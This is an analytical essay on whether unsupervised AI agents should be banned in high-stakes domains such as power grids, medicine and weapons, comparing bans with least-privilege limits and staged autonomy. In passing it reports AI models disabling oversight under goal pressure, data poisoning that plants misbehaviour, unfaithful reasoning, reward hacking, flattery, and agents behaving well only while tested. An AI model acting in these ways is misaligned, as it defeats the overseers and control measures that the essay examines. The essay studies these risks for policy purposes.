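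One argument for a ban is that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without one. Agents that check their work do better, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps which are safe individually can be harmful in combination. For example, a power grid that can survive the loss of either of two parallel lines might not survive the loss of both, so a safeguard that checks each command separately could approve two commands that together cause a blackout. Broad access also makes an agent more useful to someone who hijacks it. And people tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

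This analysis makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy, but it can't show how steeply, because Mitchell and colleagues identify kinds of harm without estimating how often each occurs. They also say they find "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with their view that agents become more helpful at every level. Their claim is easier to defend if they mean that it is unclear what the fifth level adds to the fourth.

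### Twelve arguments and six replies

Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale of autonomy from 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second also adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. The grid agent is at the second level, so it again falls outside the definition. Adewumi and colleagues still regard second-level autonomous weapons without oversight as enough for an existential threat.

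Supporters of a ban give twelve arguments. The first is that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. Seven more concern bad values or behaviour, such as deception, social bias and reward hacking (earning a high score in training by unintended means). The last four concern security, job losses, blind trust in AI and the growing number of AI incidents.

Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to disable oversight after strong prompting to pursue a goal, and studies in which fewer than 50 poisoned training examples were sometimes enough to plant targeted misbehaviour. They also point out that a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. This supports the case against unsupervised agents, but it also weakens human supervision as a remedy, because the operator who approves a switching command may be relying on that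 same reasoning. The incident data they cite is weaker evidence. Media reports of AI incidents rose from under 100 to over 600, with the sharpest increase starting a few months after ChatGPT's launch, but wider use and more press attention would produce a rise like that even if each use had become safer.

The paper then answers six objections:

- **People slow progress down.** Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people altogether would leave them without a meaningful contribution or control over their lives.
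- **Developers should make AI friendly instead.** Most developers already try, and the training methods they use can themselves produce reward hacking and flattery.
- **Companies have safety protocols.** These are welcome but guarantee nothing.
- **Agents can learn to cooperate with people.** An agent that can change its goals might stop cooperating.
- **A truly autonomous agent would be ethical.** This objection follows Kant, for whom acting autonomously means acting on moral principle. The reply is that humans are autonomous and still fight wars.
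- **Full autonomy is impossible.** The ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, so there is no good reason to rule it out.

The reply about safety protocols needs more support, since no technology comes with a guarantee. Adewumi and colleagues mention a 95% reduction in harmful outputs from Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. If a similar method cut catastrophic actions by 95%, expected catastrophes on the invented grid would fall from 0.06 a year to 0.003, and a regulator might well accept that. A better reply, from Xu and colleagues, is that safety in one setting may not carry over to another. In their simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to take the catastrophic action in war scenarios but sometimes took it in laboratory ones.

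Adewumi and colleagues also reject any time limit on their objection to full autonomy, because they think some of their arguments will always hold. The argument from poor measurement, by contrast, would no longer apply if measurement improved.

### The precautionary argument

Taken together, these papers support a more compact argument, which uses the three factors of deployment, autonomy and behaviour:

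1. Nobody can measure well enough how often an agent with the power to cause a catastrophe would do so.
2. The harm would be irreversible.
3. The law can reach the other two factors, deployment and autonomy.
4. So, in high-stakes domains, the law should bring the product of those two factors close to zero.

The attraction of this argument is that it works without an estimate of the behaviour factor. A probability can't be greater than 1, so

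P(catastrophe) ≤ P(deployment) × P(autonomy | deployment).

In the invented example, 60 grid agents switch lines without approval. Suppose we know only that each has between a 0.001% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The expected number of catastrophes is then between 0.0006 and 0.6 a year, a range too wide to be much use. If a ban leaves only one such agent, run by a utility that breaks the rule, the top of that range falls to 0.01 a year.

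A ban on unsupervised deployment reduces catastrophic risk only by limiting agents' autonomy. It prevents no catastrophes if the people who approve the agents' actions click through everything, so the case for a ban depends on whether the evidence shows that human review works.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put models in charge of simulated countries. Every model escalated at some point, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the escalation. They concluded that limits on deployment would be difficult to formulate. That favours a blanket rule, because regulators can't write a rule that permits only the safe cases if they can't predict when a model will escalate.

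Later models have not settled the matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on scenarios written by experts. The models nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons but made nuclear threats far more often, and their answers often changed from one run to the next. Researchers can deal with unstable answers by running more simulations, but it is harder to deal with the finding that a model's tendencies in a crisis often don't carry over to arms control or to decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons. Even many runs in one setting may therefore reveal little about how a model would behave in another, such as a real control room.

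The second premise explains why a regulator shouldn't wait and see. If a harm is reversible, people can allow an agent, watch what it does and withdraw it when it fails, but they can't learn this way from a nuclear war. A government can repeal a mistaken ban, although nobody gets back the benefits lost in the meantime. Irreversibility varies between domains, however. Engineers can restore a regional grid, even if they can't bring back people who died in the blackout.

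The third premise is fairly secure for now, because an inspector can check what a utility has installed and connected. The law can also regulate model behaviour, for example by requiring tests, but this helps only if the tests are informative.

The argument therefore depends most on its first premise. Aircraft crashes are irreversible and the law can ground any aircraft, yet governments allow passenger flights because engineers can show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. If developers could show the same for agents, the argument would support a licence with a strict safety standard, and the case for a ban would largely disappear. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, a 2025 article, similarly argues that if agents are to take consequential actions autonomously, people's ability to understand, explain and verify their behaviour must keep pace with what the agents can do.

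The argument also has an unstated premise, which is that when nobody can measure a risk, the people who want to impose it must show that it is acceptable. That seems right for nuclear weapons, where an autonomous agent offers little that could justify the danger. It is more contestable in medicine, where keeping a useful agent out can also lead to deaths, and a full case for a ban has to account for such harms.

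### Who answers for the harm?

A second argument is that unsupervised agents leave nobody clearly responsible. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) describes a hypothetical failure that several parties could have prevented, including the developer, who could have made the model more reliable. In such a case, each party could blame the others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports ten substantial vulnerabilities found during two weeks of testing autonomous agents, and treats responsibility for the agents' behaviour as an open question. If an operator must approve each action, there is at least a person who made the decision.

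Accountability is a weaker reason for a ban than the precautionary argument. A legislature can make someone liable without prohibiting anything, and Xu and colleagues want developers to be liable for their systems' decisions in sensitive settings. Requiring human approval can also put the blame on the wrong person, since an operator with two seconds per request would be held responsible for decisions that nobody could have checked. Accountability does support a ban where the damage would exceed what the responsible company could pay, because the threat of a lawsuit then deters too little.

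### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Mitchell and colleagues end with a case from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) help to reconstruct a similar scare from the year before. On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Fighters had already taken off, as had the president's airborne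 command post, without Carter aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), six minutes passed between the first warning and the satellite check.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused a false missile alert at NORAD. NORAD's routine messages normally reported zero missiles, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders called off further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable step.

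These cases support the ban in two ways. First, they show that even fairly simple machines can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Nobody had predicted the faults, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure of 1979 could not be replicated. Second, because people decided whether to launch, there was time to find evidence from another source, whereas an agent with authority to launch might have acted on the first warning displayed.

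But the people involved were less reliable than Brown suggested. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and changed course only because the third call came in time. The National Security Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, who argues that the same alarms could have ended much worse during a political crisis or at the moment of a Soviet missile test. The record also suffers from selection bias, because if people had failed to catch a false alarm, the resulting war might have left few historians to record it. The record therefore shows that people can catch such errors, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how often they do.

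The independent sensors mattered as much as the people did. A program could have compared the displays with the radar and satellite data, and an operator who saw only the faulty display could have done little. The history is therefore a strong reason to keep agents away from launch decisions, where a few minutes of doubt are very valuable. It is less relevant to a power grid, where the safe response to a fault may have to come within a second.

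### Would the argument also ban autopilots?

An autopilot adjusts an aircraft's controls without the pilot approving each movement. Protective relays on the power grid disconnect faulty lines faster than any operator could react. A rule against unsupervised machines in high-stakes domains would seem to prohibit both, which would make flying and electricity more dangerous.

The precautionary argument need not lead to this result, because its first premise is false of these devices. A relay opens a breaker when measurements cross limits an engineer has set. Engineers can test it across the conditions it will face and estimate how often it fails from long service records. A language-model agent chooses its steps as it goes and may behave differently after an update. A well-written ban would therefore cover agents whose behaviour nobody can bound and exempt relays.

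Supporters of a ban who give this reply would have to let an agent switch lines unsupervised if it built up a record as good as a relay's. Someone whose objection is about measurement can accept that. Adewumi and colleagues, who accept no time limit, would need a different distinction, such as the one they draw between automated systems, which do what their designers coded, and autonomous ones, which make decisions themselves and learn from their surroundings. Some devices, such as a relay whose limits come from a trained model, will be hard to classify either way.

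### Comparing agents with real people

Critics can also object that supporters of a ban compare a flawed agent with an alert, well-informed person. Real operators get tired, panic and misread screens. If human operators caused a catastrophe at a rate of 0.2% a year and the agent's true rate were 0.1%, replacing the agent with a person would double the risk. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that strong AI could offset human error, but they answer only that people should always keep some control.

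Under a ban on unsupervised agents, a utility could keep its agent if it added a person to check it, so the relevant comparison is between the agent alone and the agent with a reviewer. An attentive reviewer catches some of the agent's errors, even without being better than it at switching power lines. People also tend to make their mistakes at different times, while 60 copies of one model might all open the wrong breaker during the same heatwave.

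That answer fails where checking takes too long. If a patient needs a drug within seconds and the only doctor is in another room, waiting for approval may do more harm than the agent's occasional mistakes. In such cases a supporter of the ban has to compare the agent with the care the patient would get without it. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. No one has ever launched a nuclear strike on a false alarm, and it is hard to see how an agent could improve on that record.

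## The case for limiting permissions and extending autonomy in stages

A ban on unsupervised agents rules out every action an agent might take alone. The main alternative is to decide action by action. A utility could let the grid agent reschedule maintenance and open a few minor lines by itself, require approval for everything else, and extend its permissions as evidence builds up. Limiting permissions caps the damage however the agent behaves, but extending them in stages protects people only if the agent's behaviour in the early stages shows how it will behave later.

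### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It names five levels after the role the user plays. In the grid's control room, they would look roughly like this:

| User's role | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer plans the repair and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as a power-flow calculation |
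| Collaborator | The engineer and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the engineer can take over the agent's share at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the repair but asks for the engineer's knowledge and preferences, such as which district can best spare power |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
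| Observer | The agent decides everything, and the engineer can only read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Like Reid and colleagues, the essay treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can build an agent for any of the five roles without changing its capability. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that does sums in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but little agency, and the reverse is true of an agent with dozens of tools that stops for feedback before using them. A utility can therefore make the grid agent safer by limiting what it can act on or by making it check with a person more often.

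The choice is more constrained than this suggests, because an approval step causes a greater relative delay as agents get faster. If the agent can plan a repair in ten seconds but the engineer needs five minutes to check it, requiring the engineer's approval gives up most of the speed the utility paid for.

We also can't tell from the roles whether anyone is supervising. An approver may have only two seconds to review each request, and could be a program, since the essay counts other AI agents as users.

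### Certificates of autonomy

The essay proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back. A certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a utility that gave its agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

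The essay suggests finding an agent's level by first testing it with no human help. If it reaches the pass mark alone, it is at the observer level. Otherwise the testers let a person approve and reject actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent passes. This works well for an agent whose software halts until somebody answers, because that agent can't finish alone, but less well for one that merely tends to ask. Such an agent might need advice to pass a hard test, receive a consultant-level certificate, and then handle an easier job on the live grid without consulting anyone. The certificates would be more reliable if certifiers required the software around the model to enforce the pause.

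Even an accurate certificate is, by itself, weak evidence of how dangerous an agent is. The essay compares two agents that can earn money, one of which first needs a simple approval from its user. If the user readily approves, the two pose similar risks.

### Counting actions instead of computation

Regulators would find it easier to limit autonomy if they could measure it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes counting the consecutive actions an agent takes without human involvement. Existing rules are mostly based on how much computation went into training the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens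 (pieces of text) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Osogami objects that agents gain much of their ability to reason while they are running. The same trained model could consider three switching plans or three million. Regulators could try to limit computation at that stage too, but it is hard to say where one run ends. An agent may store its results for another agent to use later, many copies may work on the same problem in parallel, and some agents keep learning as they work.

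In its basic form, the proposed rule holds that if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, then sequences of T actions carry low risk, and agents may take T actions in a row. For example, if repairs of up to ten actions have a long, clean record, the agent may try eleven. Osogami would prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions, because nobody can be certain that they are safe. An inspector can apply this rule without knowing the state of the world, which helps because software can log an agent's actions far more easily than it can describe everything they affect.

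The rule relies on the assumption that each single action is harmless in normal conditions, because developers can spot and remove harmful ones. That assumption is weak for a power grid, where opening one line is routine in spring but may start a cascade during a heatwave. The number of actions also depends on how an action is defined, since a single tool call could run a script that opens forty breakers. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, which would probably take an agent many steps. Limiting the number of actions helps prevent a blackout only if there is also a limit on what each action can do.

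### Registration, recall and human approval

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) recommends that the US Congress set up an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing an agent that can handle money, control devices or run code, a company would have to enter it in a federal register, listing what the agent can do, where it may operate, how the company tested it and whom to call in an emergency. High-capability agents would have to stay within a set of pre-approved actions, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could quickly suspend a deployment that went wrong.

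Recall would help most when failures happen one after another. If one of the 60 hypothetical agents that switch freely blacks out its grid on Monday, CISA could suspend the other 59 before the same weather reaches them on Wednesday. Recall would not help if all 60 failed on the same afternoon. Utilities would also need to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without the agent, or the suspension could cause harm.

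The Center's third proposal would require a professional to review and approve any agent action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. For switching operations on the power grid, that professional would be an engineer, and the requirement would be almost the same as a ban on unsupervised agents. Supporters of staged autonomy and supporters of a ban therefore differ mainly over whether evidence could ever justify dropping the approval step.

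### What the grid agent keeps under least privilege

Least privilege is the security rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues turn it into a checklist and apply it to an agent that manages an email inbox. The agent loses internet access, because the user can supply what it needs. It also loses permission to delete messages, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. It can still see the calendar, but only which hours are free.

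Suppose the grid agent's task is to suggest how to relieve an overloaded line. The same questions lead to something like this:

| Access | Does the task need it? | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Live voltages, flows and breaker positions | Yes | A one-way copy, with no route back into the control network |
| Power-flow simulator | Yes | Full use |
| Maintenance records | Yes, to know which lines are out of service | Permission to read but not edit |
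| Messages to staff | Yes, to deliver suggestions | One channel to the control-room screen |
| Opening and closing breakers | No, the operator can send the command | Nothing |
| Changing generator output | No, the operator can do this too | Nothing |
| Writing and running its own code | No, ready-made tools are enough | Nothing |
| Internet | No, the utility can supply weather forecasts | Nothing |

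The one-way copy follows the joint guidance led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. With these limits, an agent that malfunctions or falls under an attacker's control can still give bad advice, but it can't act on it.

Which permissions the agent keeps depends heavily on how the utility words the task. If the task is to relieve overloads at night with nobody on duty, the agent needs to open breakers, so it keeps that permission. Least privilege removes access that a task doesn't require, but it doesn't help decide whether to give the agent the task. Stix and colleagues ask separately whether to reject the deployment because the remaining risks outweigh the benefits.

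A utility that does let an agent control switching can still limit what the agent does. Software outside the model could refuse any command that would cut off more than 5 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes, or open the second of two parallel lines. As long as the agent can't alter that software, the limits hold whether a bad command comes from a faulty goal, an outdated reading or a hacker. Stix and colleagues advise repeating the checklist regularly and whenever the risk changes, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one.

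### Permissions that change with the situation

A fixed list of permissions has a weakness of its own, because an agent's reliability varies from hour to hour and the list does not. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, give the example of permission to read email. An agent can use it to summarise meeting notes or, after reading a malicious message, to collect password-reset links. They suggest scoring each action as

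safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action.

The software allows the action above a high threshold, refers it to a person between that threshold and a lower one, and blocks it below the lower one.

In an example with invented scores and thresholds of 2 and 1, the grid agent proposes opening a minor line with a risk of 0.3. Trust in its readings is 0.9 and trust in its plan is 0.8, so the margin is 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.4, and the line opens. If half the sensors stop updating and trust in the readings falls to 0.4, the margin drops to about 1.1 and the operator has to decide. For a major line with a risk of 0.9, the margin is only 0.8 even with good readings, so the software refuses.

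It is hard to see where trustworthy scores would come from. An attacker who feeds the agent false but plausible readings would keep the trust score high just when it should fall. The scheme is safest when added to fixed limits, so that a low score can remove permissions but a high score can't add new ones.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents at all. They prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Their proof uses an agent instructed to simulate another program and delete a system's files only if that program eventually stops. Predicting what the agent will do would require predicting whether an arbitrary program stops, which no program can do in general. But software can block a forbidden action without predicting it, by comparing each command with a list of permissions. The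 limitation of such a list is that it allows harmful uses of a permission along with sensible ones.

### Utah's acne pilot

Since October 2026, an AI system in Utah has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne under a one-year pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can use Nolla Health's app without visiting a doctor. The system covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne, and uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatment pathways. It can't devise its own treatments, which limits the harm a bad choice could do.

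For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, physicians check a sample each week. Physicians therefore stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first stage, but acne creams act slowly, so a physician who spots a mistake the next day can often stop the treatment before it does much harm. Next-day review would not work for actions that take effect immediately, such as tripping a circuit breaker.

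Utah had already extended autonomy in stages with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, addictive drugs and changes to a patient's treatment. The state can make such arrangements because its AI office and an industry's regulator may together adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

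Some of the state's medical regulators were unhappy with this. Eleven of the 14 members of the medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in pilots of this type becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is accurate, but whether it is a fault depends on what the earlier, continuous review can establish.

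### What a clean record shows

Suppose a physician checks n prescriptions and finds no serious harm. If each prescription independently had a probability p of causing such harm, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So after 100 prescriptions without serious harm, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. The limit falls to about 1.2% after 250 prescriptions and 0.6% after 500.

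Physicians' review of early cases is quite informative about common errors. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, a physician would have a 98% chance of disagreeing at least once in the first 100 cases and would expect to disagree about 20 times in 500, which is enough to notice a pattern and correct it. The Doctronic pilot seems to have worked this way. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's AI office rates the reported incidents from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

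A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 is harder to detect. A set of 500 prescriptions would have a 95% chance of including no such case, and it would take about 30,000 prescriptions without one to show that the rate is no higher. Detection is slower still if physicians check only a sample. If they check one prescription in ten, an average of ten such harms will occur for each one in the sample, though a badly hurt patient would probably complain without waiting for a reviewer. This is tolerable for mild acne because a rare bad outcome affects one person at a time and doctors can withdraw the product.

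The same numbers would be alarming for an agent that makes 200 switching decisions a year on a power grid. After 500 clean decisions, its risk of catastrophe could still be 0.6% per decision, or 1.2 expected catastrophes a year. Showing that the risk meets the earlier example's target of 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 clean agent-years. Even if all 300 utilities with an agent kept their approval step and pooled their records, that would take ten years.

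Engineers can learn faster by counting small mistakes as well as disasters. Suppose simulations show that one wrong switching decision in a hundred would black out the region. If the agent then made 500 decisions without a mistake, engineers could put the risk of catastrophe below 0.006% per decision, or 1.2% a year. That limit is a hundred times lower per decision than they would get by counting disasters alone, but it is still twelve times the target, and it is only as reliable as the simulations.

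All these calculations assume that later cases resemble earlier ones. Five hundred decisions in mild weather are little evidence of how a model will behave in a heatwave that makes every copy misread its sensors. Osogami points out that an agent could also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or act harmlessly until a set date. A clean record of any length would then be no evidence of safety, and only the limits on permissions would protect anyone.

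For the grid, it therefore makes more sense to base the stages on the size of the possible harm than on the number of clean cases. The agent could start with lines whose loss would darken one street, then move up to a suburb. At each of these stages, a failure would be small enough to learn from. This stops working for lines that could bring down the region, because the first failure there could be catastrophic, and good conduct on small lines is weak evidence that the agent would avoid cascading failures on large ones. A careful supporter of staging would keep the approval step for those lines, and so would agree with supporters of the ban about the most dangerous actions.

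### The pressure to keep extending

The strongest worry about this approach is that permissions will keep growing once they start. Suppose the utility doubles the 5-megawatt limit after every clean year. After ten years the agent can cut off 5,120 megawatts, enough for millions of homes, though no single increase looked reckless. Osogami's rule has a similar weakness, since each extra action seems reasonable when slightly shorter sequences have gone well.

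Low fees leave little to pay a physician to check every case, which also gives the companies a strong reason to want review to become rarer. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month for the acne service, and Dinsmore puts a Doctronic renewal at $4. Utah has already expanded AI's permissions once. The Doctronic agreement of January 2026 excluded new prescriptions, but by October the state had let a different company's AI issue them, although only for a mild condition and from a short list.

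Supporters of staging can build in some safeguards against permissions steadily widening. A regulator could set an upper limit in advance that stays fixed even if the agent has a clean record, and make permissions expire unless somebody renews them. The proposed autonomy certificates already do part of this, because they lapse when the model, tools or surroundings change. The approval step can also return automatically after a serious error. Another option is to give the agent no way to request wider permissions. Stix and colleagues think there is probably little risk of an agent talking its user into granting them in that case.

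These safeguards work only if someone refuses profitable extensions of autonomy when nothing has yet gone wrong. A ban faces the same pressure, since lawmakers can weaken it one exemption at a time. But an exemption usually requires a public decision, while a utility can raise a megawatt limit by editing a settings file.

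## The case against a ban

In May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a bill requiring self-driving trucks to carry a licensed commercial driver who would watch the road and be ready to step in. The votes were 59 to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill. In his veto letter, quoted in Aspen Public Radio's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026), he called driver error the leading cause of accidents and argued for keeping tools that could make people safer.

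Polis's argument against banning unsupervised AI is the most direct. It holds that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, requiring a person leads to more deaths. Opponents also argue that human approval is sometimes too slow, that rivals won't show the same restraint, and that existing law deals with careless companies. Some go further and expect humanity to hand certain decisions to AI permanently.

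### Where the machine makes fewer mistakes

Driverless taxis provide the best measurements. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, has published crash figures for 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025.

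The reduction in crashes with serious injury or death was 95%, but this figure is based on fewer events. Waymo's dashboard for the period to March 2026 shows a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer such crashes, which implies about 3 for its cars and about 50 for human drivers. Luck could explain part of that gap, but even if the cars would normally have had nine crashes, the reduction would still be 82%.

A ban that sent these passengers back to human drivers would therefore hurt people. Requiring a supervisor in each vehicle instead would remove much of the savings that make automation worth paying for. AVIA, which represents driverless-vehicle companies, told Colorado lawmakers that requiring a human observer would in effect ban autonomous trucks.

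Waymo's record is weaker evidence about trucks, though. Quartz (2026) notes that the company's cars drive only on city roads it has already mapped, and Polis conceded in his letter that autonomous trucks were not yet widely used in the country.

Waymo's record is even weaker evidence about language-model agents. Human drivers crash often enough for researchers to calculate a reliable crash rate and compare it with that of driverless cars on the same streets. Regional blackouts caused by one operator's bad switching decision are too rare to allow a similar comparison. Waymo's software also does a single job, whereas a utility can give a language-model agent a new tool or task overnight.

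An AI system with a good average record can also carry a risk of rare disaster that the record doesn't show. Suppose a system that sets drug doses in every hospital in a country prevents 100 deaths a year, but a shared fault could one day kill 10,000 patients before anybody noticed. The system saves lives on balance only if the chance of that fault is below 1% a year. Hospitals might confirm within a few years that it prevents 100 deaths a year by comparing death rates. But because they all share one system, confirming from experience alone that the chance of the fault is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a disaster.

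Supporters of a ban can therefore accept Waymo's figures and still want the dosing system supervised. Their position is weaker where the worst outcome is minor. A ban that covered all of medicine would also stop an agent from prescribing acne cream unsupervised, and patients would lose a cheap service without being much safer from catastrophe. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests a similar division for US law, with lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars, and stronger oversight of AI agents.

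Even the governors who vetoed human-operator bills wanted extra limits where one failure could do unusually serious damage. Polis had offered to require a person only in vehicles with hazardous, oversized or overweight loads. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, California's governor, Newsom (2024), rejected a similar truck bill but pointed to draft rules for driverless trucks. Those rules would bar the trucks from carrying passengers or hazardous materials and require companies to get permits in phases.

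Newsom has also changed course on human review. In 2025, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, he vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, citing its "overly broad restrictions". A year later he signed a successor with the same central rule, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), although the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost. Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) reports that another new law keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. That law comes close to banning unsupervised agents in one high-stakes domain.

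### When nobody has time to approve

Cyber defence is the clearest case where human approval may take too long. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, Microsoft alone blocks tens of billions of threats a year. That is several hundred every second, too many for staff to approve one at a time.

Suppose an attacker's agent gets into the imaginary utility's network and takes over another substation every ten seconds. The utility's own agent spots the attack and proposes cutting the link the attacker is using. If an engineer needs five minutes to check the proposal, the attacker gains 30 more substations. Armed forces accepted this reasoning long before language models existed. Warships carry guns, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

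Supporters of a ban can reply that people may approve a response in advance. For example, engineers could decide that software should cut a substation's outside link whenever certain warning signs appear. The software need not be a language-model agent, and engineers can test it as they test a protective relay. Many defensive actions also do little harm when they are wrong. An office computer disconnected by mistake can be reconnected in minutes, so a ban on unsupervised catastrophic actions would not cover disconnecting it.

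Speed is a much worse reason to let an agent open breakers by itself. An attacker who knows that the agent reacts instantly could fake an attack to trick it into blacking out the region. The 1979 false alarm at NORAD also looked like a real attack, and the minutes spent checking other sensors helped prevent a disaster.

Opponents of a ban can still reply that attackers with capable AI will improvise, and no list of approved responses can cover everything they might try. An agent may find a defence that isn't on the list. This is a good argument for letting it isolate computers on its own initiative, within a fixed limit on how much it can disconnect. It doesn't justify removing the limit, because nobody has tested the agent on attacks that nobody anticipated.

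### If rivals don't hold back

The competition argument is most serious in warfare, where a country that keeps a person involved in every decision could lose to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies field them first. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) lists this among his past remarks.

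A simple game shows how far the argument reaches. Two states each choose whether to deploy unsupervised weapons. A state that deploys alone gains an advantage of A, and its rival loses the same amount. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out. Each deployment also creates a risk of accidental war, which costs both states R. With A = 3 and R = 1, the results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
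|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | State 0, rival 0 | State −4, rival +2 |
| **State deploys** | State +2, rival −4 | State −2, rival −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the state does better by deploying. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and end up at −2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. The argument is therefore a sound objection to one country holding back alone, but it also gives both countries a reason to want a treaty, provided each can check that the other complies.

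The result depends on A being larger than R. If R is 4, a state does better by holding back even when its rival deploys, because its own weapons add more danger than advantage. Nuclear launch decisions probably fit this case, since an agent that can launch by itself adds little to a force that can already retaliate, and one false alarm could destroy both countries. Missile defence on a ship is closer to the case where A is larger than R. A ban on all autonomous weapons would treat the two alike, which is a weakness.

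The argument from competition is less persuasive outside warfare. A utility with a regional monopoly won't lose customers to one that uses an unsupervised agent. Hospitals do compete, but a ban that applies to all of them gives none an advantage over the others.

Politicians also care a lot about competing with other places for industry. In his 2024 message, Newsom pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state to actively prohibit them. Polis also worried about falling behind. The Trump administration makes a similar argument at the national level. In *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*, Rivera (2026) describes the administration's view that American leadership in AI requires freedom from unnecessary regulation, and cites a June 2026 executive order that rejects mandatory licensing of AI models.

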